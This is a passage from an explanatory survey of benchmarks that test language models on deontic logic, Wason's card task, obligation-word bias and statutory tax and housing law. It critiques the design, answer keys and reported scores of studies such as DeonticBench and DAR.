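The same researchers also tested syllogisms, which combine a general rule with a fact about a case. For example, if all first-year students must submit assignments and Mia is not required to, then Mia is not a first-year student. On these, GPT-4o did better with norms than with certainty, scoring 78.3% against 62.9% when given no examples and 92.3% against 84.0% when given some.

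The published scores for the two Llama models on this task are identical in every column. This is almost certainly a copying error, because the results by type of content imply that the larger model scored about 71% on norms when given no examples, but the main table lists 56.25%. When given no examples, the other two models also did better on norms, GPT-4o-mini by about six points and Phi-4 by less than one.

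The answer key treats one questionable epistemic pattern as valid, which may have made norms look easier by comparison. Suppose that if the landlord files a claim today, it is certain that the tenant will leave, and suppose it is not certain that he will leave. According to the answer key, it follows that she does not file today. But she may not have decided yet, in which case his leaving is uncertain now and she may still file this afternoon. It is therefore reasonable to reject the inference, but a model that does so is marked wrong.

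### Wason's card task

Much of the same team then used a classic puzzle from psychology. In the selection task, which Peter Wason introduced in 1966, people see a rule and four cards, and have to say which cards they would turn over to check it. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, include the rule "If it is sunny, then the guard is obliged to unlock the door." We can think of each card as a day, with the weather on one side and the guard's behaviour on the other. The visible sides are:

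1. Sunny
2. Rainy
3. Guard unlocking the door
4. Guard leaving

The right answer is cards 1 and 4. The guard may have left the door locked on the sunny day, and it may have been sunny on the day he left the door locked. The rule doesn't cover rainy days, and a guard who unlocks the door can't have broken the rule, whatever the weather.

People find the task very hard when the rule is abstract. If the rule says that a card with an odd number on one side has a capital letter on the other, fewer than 10% choose the right pair. They do much better when the rule is a norm about something concrete, such as that a nurse must wear gloves if blood is spilled. Some psychologists take this as evidence that people have separate mental mechanisms for reasoning about norms.

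Abe and colleagues wrote 20 deontic rules and 20 descriptive ones, and made four versions of each by adding "not" to the first half, the second half, both or neither. They gave the resulting 80 deontic and 80 descriptive problems to nine open-weight models, and counted an answer as correct only if it named exactly the right cards. These are some of the percentages without examples:

| Model | Deontic rules | Descriptive rules |
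|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.8 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.5 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5 | 52.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.5 | 12.5 |

The first four are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering. All nine models did better on deontic rules with every prompt. Abe and colleagues report a largest gap of 41.2 points in their text, but their results include a 45-point gap for Qwen3-14B.

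Language models may have done better on the deontic rules because these describe situations that make sense, whereas the descriptive rules pair things at random, such as multiples of 3 with musical instruments. The results therefore don't establish that models, like people, are especially good at reasoning about norms. Some of the deontic rules are odd too, such as the one that obliges a guard to unlock a door when it is sunny. The best control would have been the same sentence without the duty, "If it is sunny, the guard unlocks the door."

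Careful readers may also have lost marks because the prompt doesn't state that each card has a symbol on one side and a colour on the other. One descriptive rule is "If a symbol is a spiral, then the opposite side is a primary color", and the cards show a spiral, a triangle, red and green. The correct choice in the answer key is to turn over the spiral and the green card. But the triangle could have a spiral on its other side, which would break the rule because a triangle isn't a primary colour. A strict reader would therefore turn over the triangle as well.

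The mistakes of the strongest model, gpt-oss-120b, fit this explanation. On the 20 descriptive rules without "not", it turned over the card corresponding to the triangle 8 times. On the 20 where "not" appears only in the second half, even a strict reader has no reason to turn that card over, and the model never did. When both halves contain "not", a strict reader has a similar reason to turn over a different extra card, and the model did so in 9 of 20 cases. These extra cards account for 17 of its 24 errors on descriptive rules. The deontic rules don't mention the sides of cards, so the problem doesn't arise there. Much of this model's apparent advantage on norms may therefore come from the wording.

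The weaker models often picked the cards whose words matched the rule and overlooked "not". If the guard must *not* unlock the door, the card that might reveal a breach is "Guard unlocking the door", which matches the rule's words. If he *must* unlock it, the card to check is "Guard leaving", which doesn't match. Without examples, gpt-oss-20b selected the right card in 92.5% of problems where it matched the rule's words and 47.5% where it didn't. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 100% and 47.5%. Such a model might notice a landlord who changed the locks but miss one who failed to keep the heating on. The two Qwen models and gpt-oss-120b selected the right card every time, whether or not it matched.

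Abe and colleagues left out permissions, because nothing can violate one. If a visitor *may* enter when the lamp is on, no card needs turning over. The near-perfect scores therefore cover only duties and prohibitions, and we can't infer from them whether these models would handle the step from "obligatory" to "permitted" better than GPT-4o did.

### Words that sound like obligations

*Deontological Keyword Bias* tests whether words such as "should" lead language models to infer obligations where none exist. For example, "You should take an umbrella when it rains" is good advice, but nobody has a duty to carry an umbrella.

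Researchers took 445 sentences from a dataset about duties and 445 from a dataset of everyday situations that they treated as free of obligations. They asked models whether each sentence "is deontic", with and without an added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to". GPT-4o classified 2% of the everyday sentences as deontic without such a word and 98% with one. The rate rose from 1% to 86% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0% to 54% for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over the models, "must" had the strongest effect on everyday sentences (86%) and "have to" the weakest (64%).

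The question behind these apparently damning numbers is strange, because "deontic" is a linguist's term and a sentence with "must" in it is arguably deontic whether or not the duty it describes exists. "You must wear a hat on Tuesdays" expresses an obligation even though you have none. The researchers found the same tendency when they asked whether the sentence "is an obligation" and whether it "mandates compliance in all cases". That weakens the objection, but a model could still have taken these questions to be about the sentence's meaning rather than whether the duty exists.

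People also respond to obligation words, but much less than GPT-4o does. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), people rated the everyday sentences 1.90 on average without an obligation word and 3.33 with one. GPT-4o's average rating rose from 0.10 to 4.90.

The opposite mistake, failing to recognise a duty, may matter more in practice. When the sentences about duties contained no obligation word, GPT-4o recognised only 6% of them as deontic and gave them an average rating of 0.30, compared with 3.11 from people. Law often imposes duties without these words. For example, English law prohibits lockouts by making them an offence, so a reader who looked only for "must not" could miss the prohibition.

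To reduce the bias, the researchers propose a prompt that combines labelled examples with demonstrations of the reasoning behind each label. They argue that a model given only labels may copy them without understanding, and that a model told only to reason may justify its answer by pointing out that the sentence contains "must". They report that the combination reduces the bias. It requires no retraining, but whoever chooses the examples has to decide what counts as an obligation.

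How models interpret these words is separate from how often they write them. Hart and colleagues found that models use "should" sparingly, but that is a finding about style, and a model that rarely writes the word can still give it too much weight when reading it.

### Models from 2026

*Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang, 2024) found that the best models of the time made basic mistakes with words like "might" and "must". Later tests suggest that how well a model does depends a lot on whether it reasons before it answers.

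Andrieu and Sileo (2026), in *Same Formulas, Different Semantics*, tested whether models follow the logic they are given. In possible-worlds terms, a statement is necessary if it is true in every world accessible from the current one, and possible if it is true in at least one. "Necessary" therefore implies "possible" only if there is always at least one accessible world. If there is none, every statement is trivially necessary and no statement is possible. Likewise, "obligatory" implies "permitted" only if there is always at least one acceptable world.

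Andrieu and Sileo presented each inference twice, once under a stated condition that makes it valid and once under a condition that makes it invalid. A pair counted as correct only if the model got both right. In a set of 400 pairs that included the step from "necessary" to "possible", DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 5.8% when it answered directly and 92.5% in reasoning mode. GPT-5.6 Luna's score rose from 18.2% to 63.7%. When they answered directly, both models usually gave the same answer under both conditions.

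In that set, a model could do well by identifying only which condition was stronger. A further 160 pairs removed this shortcut, so using the condition alone would score 50%. When answering directly, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 25.0% on these pairs and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 65.0%, or 89.7% excluding pairs where it gave an unusable answer. DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 4.4% to 88.1% when it could reason.

GPT-4o gained much less from an instruction to think step by step. Its score rose by about one point on the 640 normative problems, by 8 points on the normative syllogisms and by 14 on the epistemic ones. Developers have since trained models specifically to reason, which seems to work better than asking for reasoning in the prompt. On 50 of the pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 30% when asked to write out a short derivation, while DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 86% in reasoning mode. These are different models, however,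 so the gap may not be due only to how they were made to reason.

These problems are about signals and alarms, not duties. *ModalBench*, also from 2026, includes problems in standard deontic logic among its 1,500 questions on five logical systems. The three models it tested scored between 73% and 91% overall when they reasoned step by step, and two of them did significantly better in ordinary language than in symbols. A current model with time to reason therefore seems likely to infer "permitted" from "obligatory" more reliably than GPT-4o did, at least when the wording is clear.

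### A matched test of causes and norms

None of these experiments compares causal with normative reasoning about the same scenario. The epistemic problems concern what is certain, not what an action would bring about, and the descriptive card rules concern arbitrary patterns. We also cannot compare a model's scores on the causal benchmarks with its scores on these experiments, because the problems differ in length, difficulty and subject. To test whether a model can predict an action's outcome correctly and still misjudge whether the action is allowed, researchers should keep the story the same and change only the question.

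The flat can provide one. Suppose we tell a model the following:

- If a landlord changes the locks while the tenant is out, the flat is empty the next day, unless the tenant can get in through a window.
- A landlord must not change the locks while a tenant lives in the flat, unless a court has allowed it.
- The tenant lives in the flat and is out today.

We then state whether the window opens from outside and whether a court has given permission. We ask whether the flat will be empty tomorrow if the landlord changes the locks today, and whether the rules allow her to change them today.

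| Window opens from outside | Court permission | Empty tomorrow? | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Both questions require the model to apply one general statement with one exception, so neither is logically harder. The rule mentions changing the locks rather than "excluding" the tenant because the model would otherwise have to decide whether a tenant who can climb through a window counts as excluded, and only the normative question would involve that extra step. The second question uses "Do the rules allow" because "Can she change the locks?" could be about whether she is physically able to.

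All four combinations of answers occur, so a model can't succeed by assuming that forbidden actions fail or that effective ones are allowed. We can also measure whether it confuses the two questions. Changing only the window should not change its answer about the rules, and changing only the court's decision should not change its prediction. We would ask the two questions in separate conversations so that one answer doesn't influence the other.

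A recent model was probably trained on text saying that lockouts are illegal, so it could answer "not allowed" from memory in half the cases. Some versions should therefore reverse the familiar rule, so that in an invented town landlords may change the locks freely but must not paint the hall. Others could replace the key terms in both statements with nonsense words. If this lowered the normative score much more than the causal one, the model had probably been relying more on remembered law than on the stated rules.

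The same story can also test duties that arise from a breach. The landlord has changed the locks without permission, and the tenant is standing outside. We can ask the model whether the tenant will be able to get in tonight if the landlord gives him the new key, which depends on whether the key fits. We can also ask whether the rules require her to give it to him, which depends on whether they include a duty to restore access. A model that had only learned that landlords should be kind to tenants would say the rules require it even when we had left that duty out.

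## Whether language models apply written rules correctly to a case

The rules in the tests so far fit into a sentence or two. A statute can run to many pages, most of them irrelevant to the case at hand, and the definition or exception that decides the case may be several sections away from the main rule. Applying a statute takes roughly four steps:

1. Find the provisions that bear on the question.
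2. Establish the facts that those provisions mention.
3. Follow the definitions and exceptions, which often lead to other provisions.
4. Compute the amount or draw the conclusion.

Law students learn a similar routine called IRAC (issue, rule, application, conclusion). According to *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026), IRAC also underlies LegalBench, a collection of 162 legal tasks for language models.

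### One tax bill, step by step

*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) is a test that gives a language model some rules, the facts of a case and a question. In one case, Alice's husband Harold died in February 2016. In 2017 she maintained the home where she lived with their son, born in 2000, and had a gross income of $236,422. That autumn she employed six people for farm work and paid each of them $5,012. She takes the standard deduction. The model has to work out how much tax Alice must pay for 2017, given these facts and edited versions of nine sections of the US tax code.

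Section 1 imposes the income tax, with a separate table of rates for each kind of taxpayer. Sections 3301 and 3306, which tax employers on the wages they pay, are relevant because of the farm workers. These two sections are easy to miss because the question doesn't mention employers.

The description includes most of the facts but omits some, such as whether Alice has remarried. The reference solution assumes that she hasn't.

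The statute defines a widow as a "surviving spouse" if her husband died in one of the two previous years, she has not remarried, she pays more than half the cost of a home for a dependent child, and the couple could have filed a joint return for the year he died. Another section defines who is a dependent. Alice meets all the conditions, so she pays at the rates for married couples who file jointly.

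The published example leaves out the rules on deductions, but its answer implies that Alice can deduct $10,000. This fits the amounts in the tax code before any adjustment for inflation, which are $6,000 for a surviving spouse and $2,000 each for her and her son. The rest is arithmetic:

- Taxable income: 236,422 − 10,000 = 226,422
- Income tax: 35,928.50 + 36% × (226,422 − 140,000) = 67,040.42
- Employer's tax: 6% × 6 × 5,012 = 1,804.32
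- Total: 68,844.74, which the answer key gives as $68,844

The real rates and deductions for 2017 were different, so a model that relied on memory would get the case wrong. The case therefore tests whether the model can apply the text it is given.

### What DeonticBench contains

The benchmark has 6,232 tasks, of which 5,314 (85%) are yes-or-no questions about US state housing law. In the rest, the model computes a tax (100 tasks), decides whether a claim about someone's taxes is true (276), calculates an airline passenger's total cost including baggage fees (300), or decides whether an immigration appeal succeeded (242).

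Dou and colleagues tested three ways of answering. The model could answer directly, write a program that computes the answer, or write one after seeing some worked examples. The programs are in Prolog, a logic programming language in which one states rules and facts and then asks a question. Rule 1 about the flat, with its two exceptions, could look like this:

`forbidden(exclude) :- tenancy, \+ court_order, \+ abandoned.`

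Here ":-" means "if", the commas mean "and", and "\\+" means "it cannot be proved that". If the facts include a tenancy and no court order or abandonment, Prolog concludes that excluding the tenant is forbidden. A person can check such a program line by line, and Prolog will not make a slip in the logic. But the model still has to translate the rules and the facts correctly, and in this test it does so from scratch for each case. (Translating a whole body of law once, for reuse, is a different task, which a later section covers.)

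### How the hard cases were chosen

The published scores cover only a "hard" subset of each task. Dou and colleagues had o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each write two programs for every case, and they counted a case as potentially hard if at least one of the six programs failed. Human reviewers then removed noisy or ambiguous cases. The team put some of the remaining cases in the hard subset and returned the others to the training data.

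The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often these models get an ordinary case right. Selecting cases where programs had already failed also puts program-writing at a disadvantage. This may be why seven of the eight general-purpose models did best on the true-or-false tax claims when they answered directly.

The table shows the best score of these eight models on each task.

| Task | Hard cases | Best score | 95% interval | Model and method |
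|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing a tax | 35 | 44.4% | 29 to 60 | o3, program |
| Baggage fees | 80 | 90.8% | 84 to 96 | o3, program after examples |
| True-or-false tax claims | 30 | 70.0 macro-F1 | 53 to 86 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct |
| Immigration appeals | 28 | 71.5 macro-F1 | 55 to 88 | GPT-5.1, direct |
| Housing law | 78 | 46.8 macro-F1 | 36 to 58 | GPT-5.1, program after examples |

GPT-5.2-Codex, a model specialised for programming, scored slightly higher on two of the tasks, with 45.8% on computing a tax and 95.5% on baggage fees.

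For a task with two possible answers, macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each answer, here multiplied by 100. The F1 score for "yes" is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct "yes" answers, FP the number of wrong "yes" answers, and FN the number of "no" answers that should have been "yes". The F1 score for "no" is calculated the same way. If the right answer to eight out of ten questions is "no", a model that always answers "no" is right 80% of the time. But its F1 score is 0.89 for "no" and 0 for "yes", so its macro-F1 is 44.

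The intervals are wide because there are so few cases. We can't tell whether o3 (44.4%) is better at computing a tax than GPT-5.1 (44.0%) or Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it answers directly (41.2%).

### Worse than a coin

Random guessing would score about 50 on a task where "yes" and "no" are equally common. The best housing score is no higher than that, and the eight models scored between 17 and 32 when they answered directly. The scores are low partly because the questions were selected from ones that similar models had already failed, and a model will tend to fail those again. But the selection doesn't show whether the models or the answer key were wrong.

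One of the published housing examples asks whether eviction cases in Michigan are first heard in municipal court. The statute gives jurisdiction to several courts, and makes the municipal court a proper place to start in districts where the district court doesn't operate. The answer key has "yes", but a careful lawyer might well answer "no" or "only in some places". Dou and colleagues attribute more than 90% of the housing errors they examined to applying the wrong rule, but with questions like this one, some of those errors could be defensible readings of the statute.

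The high score on baggage fees calls for similar caution. Worked examples raised o3's score from 18.5% to 90.8% and GPT-5.2's from 2.5% to 77.9%. The airline's policy is the same in every case, so an example shows the model how to encode the rules it needs. It also reveals conventions that are easy to overlook. In one case, a Business Class passenger checks four heavy bags, two of which travel free. The reference program tries every choice of two free bags and reports the lowest total fee. A model that treated the first two bags as free could apply every fee correctly and still get a different total.

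Examples instead lowered o3's score when the task was to compute a tax, from 44.4% to 15.2%. The nine tax sections are also the same in every case, but different cases depend on different parts of them, so perhaps the examples led the model to copy rules that didn't fit.

### Where the errors came from

A program that a model writes can fail by producing a wrong answer or by not running, and DeonticBench counts both as errors. Dou and colleagues found that wrong answers made up a large share of the errors on every task. When models wrote programs instead of answering directly, they gave fewer wrong answers but more often gave no usable answer. For anyone relying on the result, a crash is usually better than a wrong answer because it shows that something went wrong.

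They also compared the models' programs with the reference programs in cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 had failed every time. When the models computed a tax without examples, 52% of the errors were wrong facts, 35% were wrong rules and 13% were numerical. On baggage fees, at least three quarters of the errors were numerical.

The label "wrong facts" is slightly misleading because it includes errors about whether someone is a dependent or which kind of taxpayer she is. Harold's death in 2016 is a plain fact, but Alice's status as a surviving spouse follows from a counts-as rule, which gives plain facts a legal description. A model that gets her status wrong may have understood everything that happened to her but misapplied the definition.

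Training on such tasks raised the score of a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-32B, from 15.9% to as much as 60.4% on baggage fees with examples, but the model never reached 10% on computing a tax.

### Letting the model search the statute

*DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, let models work through a statute in steps, as a lawyer would. The rules were in a file, and models could search it with ordinary computer commands, read parts of it and run calculations in Python. The main experiments used two harnesses, the software that carries out a model's commands and returns the results. These were Terminus-2 and Terminus-KIRA, a version that does more to stop models from submitting unfinished work.

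The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 35 hard tax computations in Dou and colleagues' comparison of nine models. The first three models are proprietary and the others are open.

| Model | Direct answer | Terminus-2 | Terminus-KIRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 30 | 51 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | 29 | 54 |
| GPT-5.1 | 54 | 54 | 69 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 53 | 29 | 77 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 20 | 20 |
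| Qwen3.5-35B | 34 | 23 | 11 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 17 | 29 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 25 | 14 | 14 |
| Kimi K2 | 8 | 11 | 23 |

GPT-5.2 doubled its score with Terminus-KIRA. We can't credit the searching alone, since the model could also use Python and take many steps.

The paper's results don't support the general conclusion in its main text that the harnesses help proprietary models and hurt open ones. Qwen3.5-397B, an open model, rose from 53% to 77%, the highest score in the table, and Kimi K2 also improved. An appendix acknowledges that Terminus-KIRA was the best harness for the largest open models. On the true-or-false tax claims, five of the six open models did better with Terminus-KIRA than when answering directly, and the sixth did equally well. Five of the six also improved on immigration appeals, while GPT-5.2 got worse on both tasks. The conclusion does hold for baggage fees, where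 every open model did worse.

Speed may explain some of the losses. Models had ten minutes per case, and running out of time counted as a wrong answer. With the Terminus-KIRA harness, open models ran out of time in 24.9% of their attempts and proprietary models in 1.7%. The harness mattered too. Qwen3.5-35B scored 11% with Terminus-KIRA but 37% with Claude Code.

### Baselines that don't match

Three open models appear in both papers, and their scores for direct answers to the same hard cases are identical except for Kimi K2's on baggage fees, which is 0.9% in the first paper and 9.0% in the follow-up, presumably because of a misplaced decimal point. The follow-up therefore seems to have reused the old results for these models.

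The proprietary models' scores changed, some by more than 25 points. On computing a tax, GPT-5.1's score rose from 15.9% to 54.3% and GPT-5.2's from 20.7% to 30.3%. On baggage fees, GPT-5.2's score fell from 29.9% to 2.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's macro-F1 on immigration appeals rose from 7.2 to 55. The 7.2 may reflect a formatting problem, since the scoring counts an unreadable answer as the opposite of the right one.

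Neither paper explains the differences. In the follow-up, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 ran with reasoning turned off, but that is unlikely to have tripled GPT-5.1's score. A copying error seems more likely for GPT-5.1, because its direct scores are the same as its Terminus-2 scores on all four tasks. For GPT-5.2 on computing a tax, the new baseline is within the margin of error of the old one, and the gain from the harness is large with either baseline.

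### Programs that decline to answer

Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, had already tested models on all 100 tax computations, not just the hard ones. If a program crashed or ran for more than ten seconds, they counted the case as unanswered, meaning that the taxpayer would have to find an expert.

In another, easier arrangement, a person had already translated the nine sections into Prolog, and the model translated only the facts of the new case, after seeing translations of the five most similar cases. The table shows how many of the 100 cases each model got right, got wrong and left unanswered.

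| Model | Direct answer | Own program for rules and facts | Rules already translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 81 / 13 / 6 |
| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 / 0 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 86 / 9 / 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 / 0 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 87 / 8 / 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 / 26 / 0 | 38 / 10 / 52 | 40 / 16 / 44 |

When the models had to translate the rules into programs themselves, only o3 got more cases right than it did by answering directly. The other three got fewer right, but they also gave fewer wrong answers, because many of their programs didn't run.

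To get GPT-5 to decline in a simpler way, Jurayj and colleagues had it answer each case directly twice and accepted the answer only if both attempts agreed. It got 73 cases right and 9 wrong and left 18 unanswered, which is better on all three counts than the Prolog programs it wrote. The programs still have the advantage that an auditor can see exactly how they reached a result.

GPT-4.1 gained the most from the translated rules, rising from 39 correct answers to 87. This suggests that translating the statute had been its main difficulty, although the similar cases probably also helped. GPT-4.1 did better here than o3, even though only o3 was trained to reason at length before answering. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that long reasoning hurts performance when the task is mainly to imitate a pattern.

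### Models from autumn 2026

All the models above date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones do better on more realistic tasks. In *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, July 2025), the best models got fewer than a third of simplified American tax returns right. DAPLab's *TaxLab*, a more recent test from Columbia University, has 55 invented taxpayers and checks the returns against 3,142 rules that an accountant validated. It also withholds some of the facts, so the model has to identify what is missing and get it from a simulated taxpayer. Claude Fable 5.1 got the final outcome right in 81.8% of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 did best on a stricter measure, getting every checked field right in 64.0% of cases.

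These two tests are too different to compare directly, but the progress is clear. Filling in a tax return involves all four steps, and asking for missing facts makes the second step more realistic than it is in DeonticBench.

Finding the right rule seems to be harder for current models than calculating. *Tax Agent Bench* (2026), by the model-testing company Vals AI, consists of research questions about American corporate tax. In the September results, the best score was 87.97% on calculations but 71.08% on questions about disputes and precedent, which include working out which rules and rulings apply. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest overall score, 77.64% with partial credit, and met every requirement in 49.22% of its answers.

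The gap between meeting individual requirements and completing whole tasks is even larger in general legal work. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, built a test with tasks such as reviewing a company's contracts before a takeover. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a version of this test updated in November, Gemini 4 Argon met 96.30% of the individual requirements but met every requirement in only 27.08% of the tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* also gives no credit for work that contains a serious fabrication. The top-scoring model on that benchmark, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, met 94.4% of the requirements and completed 20.8% of the tasks.

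Such low completion rates don't mean the models are usually confused about the law. If a task had 35 independent requirements and a model met each with a probability of 96.3%, it would meet all of them only 27% of the time. Whether meeting most of the requirements is good enough depends on the work. A partner at a law firm can add a missing paragraph to a report, but a landlord who follows four of the five rules about evictions has still broken the law.

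Older tests no longer separate the best models. In the October results of Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 came first with 88.56%, and GPT-4.1, released in 2025, still scored 83.10%.

### Computing a tax and judging what is permissible

DeonticBench is named after obligation, permission and prohibition, but many of its tasks don't mention any of them. The reference program for Alice's taxes doesn't use the operators O, P or F, and it outputs a number. The housing example is about which court hears a case. Neither example involves a choice between actions, a conflict between duties, or a duty that arises from a breach. A model could do well on such tasks without being able to tell whether a landlord may lock out her tenant.

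One could reply that complying with rules in practice is largely this kind of calculation. If people must pay the tax they owe, and Alice owes $68,844, then she must pay that amount and may not pay less. Similarly, whether the landlord may charge the new rent today depends on whether 60 days have passed since she gave notice, and finding that out only requires counting days. In both cases the hard part is getting from the rules and facts to the right number, which is what these tests measure.

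This reply seems right when the rules are clear and complete. But the people who built the tax cases edited the nine sections to be self-contained and unambiguous. According to *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2026), real American tax law involves hundreds of thousands of pages of statutes, cases and guidance. In that study, a model found what appears to be a new strategy for reducing tax. Such a strategy may be permissible only in the sense that no rule forbids it yet, and a court might still reject it.

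The immigration appeals come closer to requiring judgement. In one, the question is whether someone committed a "substantial violation" of a bond, which depends on how serious the violation was, whether it was intentional, and whether the person acted in good faith. But the answer key is what the appeals office decided, so a model could score well by predicting officials' decisions without applying the rules correctly.

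Where the law leaves room for judgement, there may be no agreed answer to score models against, so researchers compare them with judges. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) gave GPT-5 a car accident case in which the court had to choose between the laws of Kansas and Nebraska. In one version the choice depended on a fixed rule, and in the other on a flexible standard. In both, moving the accident to the other state changed GPT-5's decision every time, and making a party more sympathetic never did. Human judges were less uniform, though none of these effects was statistically significant for them. A similar study, *Judge AI* (2026), found that GPT mentioned precedent in 99% of its explanations and policy in none, while judges mentioned them in 61% and 16% of theirs. Such consistency is welcome when the law is a fixed rule, but it is less clearly a virtue under a standard like "reasonable grounds",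 which exists so that courts can consider circumstances that no rule lists.

How a test scores mistakes also matters. Jurayj and colleagues estimated what a tax service would have to charge to cover the cost of its errors. They counted overpaid tax in full, $270 for each case the system declined, and a penalty of 20% of the shortfall when a return seriously understated the tax. By this measure, a service using the best system, GPT-5 with the rules already translated, would need to charge only $15.78 per return. But a shortfall of up to $5,000 adds nothing to this estimate. A program that worked out every large tax bill correctly and then subtracted $4,000 would have the same estimated cost as one that reported the right amount, even though each of those returns would break the law.

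## How causal and normative judgements depend on each other

Alice's tax bill depended only on past events. Many other rules forbid an action because of what it will cause, so applying them requires predicting its effects. Rules also influence causal judgements. When people decide what caused an accident, their answer often depends on who was breaking a rule at the time.

### Norms on acts and norms on outcomes

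"Do not change the locks" is a norm on acts. To tell whether an intervention breaks it, we only have to check whether the intervention sets L to 1. "The flat must not fall below 18 degrees" is a norm on outcomes. Removing the windows is the landlord's only option that sets the temperature directly. For the others, we have to calculate T from the equation T = 8 + 11 × H.

| Intervention | Resulting T | "Do not change the locks" | "Not below 18 degrees" |
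|---|---|---|---|
| Change the locks, do(L = 1) | 19 | Broken | Kept |
| Cut the heating, do(H = 0) | 8 | Kept | Broken |
| Remove the windows, do(T = 8) | 8 | Kept | Broken |
| Raise the rent, do(R = 1,500) | 19 | Kept | Kept |

The outcome norm covers the removal of the windows, which rule 4 did not cover because the heating stayed on. But which acts break the outcome norm depends on the equations. If the landlord insulated the flat so well that T = 18 + 3 × H, cutting the heating would leave the flat at 18 degrees and would no longer break the norm. Changing the locks breaks the act norm whatever the equations for T and V are.

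A judgement based on an outcome norm is therefore only as reliable as the forecast behind it. An agent that overestimated the insulation would wrongly classify cutting the heating as permissible. Whoever writes the norm also has to decide how it applies when nobody has intervened, such as whether the landlord is in breach as soon as a storm blows in the windows or only if she fails to repair them.

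Many legal verbs combine an act with an outcome. To "exclude" a tenant is to do something that leaves him unable to get in, so applying rule 1 requires at least a short causal model. Applying the English ban on acts "likely" to interfere with a tenant's peace or comfort also requires predicting their effects.

Even Kant's ethics, known for judging acts by principle rather than results, relies on causal claims. One of Kant's tests is whether an act would still achieve its purpose if everybody did it. A false promise to repay a loan fails because nobody would then lend money on such promises. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) therefore builds causal laws into its logic, including one under which a false promise to repay money causes the promiser to have money to travel. The logic also allows omissions to be causes, which some philosophers dispute.

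### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

Some norms depend on how a harm is connected to the goal. In the trolley problem, the standard illustration, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, the bystander is on a footbridge and can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man in front of it. Either action kills one person and saves five, but many people accept the diversion and reject the push.

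According to the doctrine of double effect, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect even when causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. In the trolley problem, pushing the man saves the five only because his body stops the trolley, whereas diverting the trolley would save them even if the side track were empty.

That last sentence is a counterfactual, so we can test it with a causal model. Suppose the flat's boiler leaks gas whenever it is running. Let K be 1 while gas is leaking and 0 otherwise, so K = H. If the landlord turns the heating off and leaves it off, then T = 8, K = 0 and V = 21. If we hold the temperature at 19 while she turns the heating off, which is do(H = 0, T = 19), the leak still stops but the tenant stays. The cold is therefore a means of emptying the flat, but only a side effect of stopping the leak.

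The intervention and its effects are the same whatever her goal is, so we can't classify the cold from the equations alone. We also need to know her goal, which may be hard to prove in court. A planning program's goal is easier to establish if its designers have written it down.

The test has two weaknesses. First, its result depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the man's blocking the trolley and his death are separate variables, the five survive even when we set his death to 0, so the test classifies his death on the footbridge as a side effect. Hardly anyone would accept that as an excuse for pushing him. Second, in a version by the philosopher Judith Thomson, the side track loops back towards the five, so the trolley would still kill them if the one person's body did not stop it. The test now classifies the death as a means, but Thomson doubted that a bit of extra track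 could make such a moral difference.

*CORDA* (2026), a test of moral reasoning in language models, avoids the dispute by telling the model which rules to follow. One of its footbridge prompts prohibits direct physical harm to humans and, with lower priority, requires the model to minimise the number of people harmed. The higher-priority rule settles the case, so the model does not need to compare five deaths with one, as the lower rule would require. A refusal counts as choosing the default outcome, in which the five die.

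### Which event was the cause

When something goes wrong, people ask what caused it. Philosophers call this a question about actual causation because it concerns one particular event rather than a general tendency. An obvious test is the but-for test, under which an event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it.

The but-for test fails when a second cause would have produced the same outcome. Suppose the landlord changes the locks and cuts the heating on the same day, and the flat is empty by the next day. Without the new locks, the cold would have driven the tenant out after 21 days. The flat would have been empty within a month either way, so the but-for test wrongly implies that changing the locks did not cause it to be empty by then.

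Pearl and another computer scientist, Joseph Halpern, proposed a definition that handles such cases. As Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, set it out, X = x is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

- X = x and the outcome both actually occurred.
- There is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that the outcome would not have occurred if X had been different and those variables had kept their actual values.
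- No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

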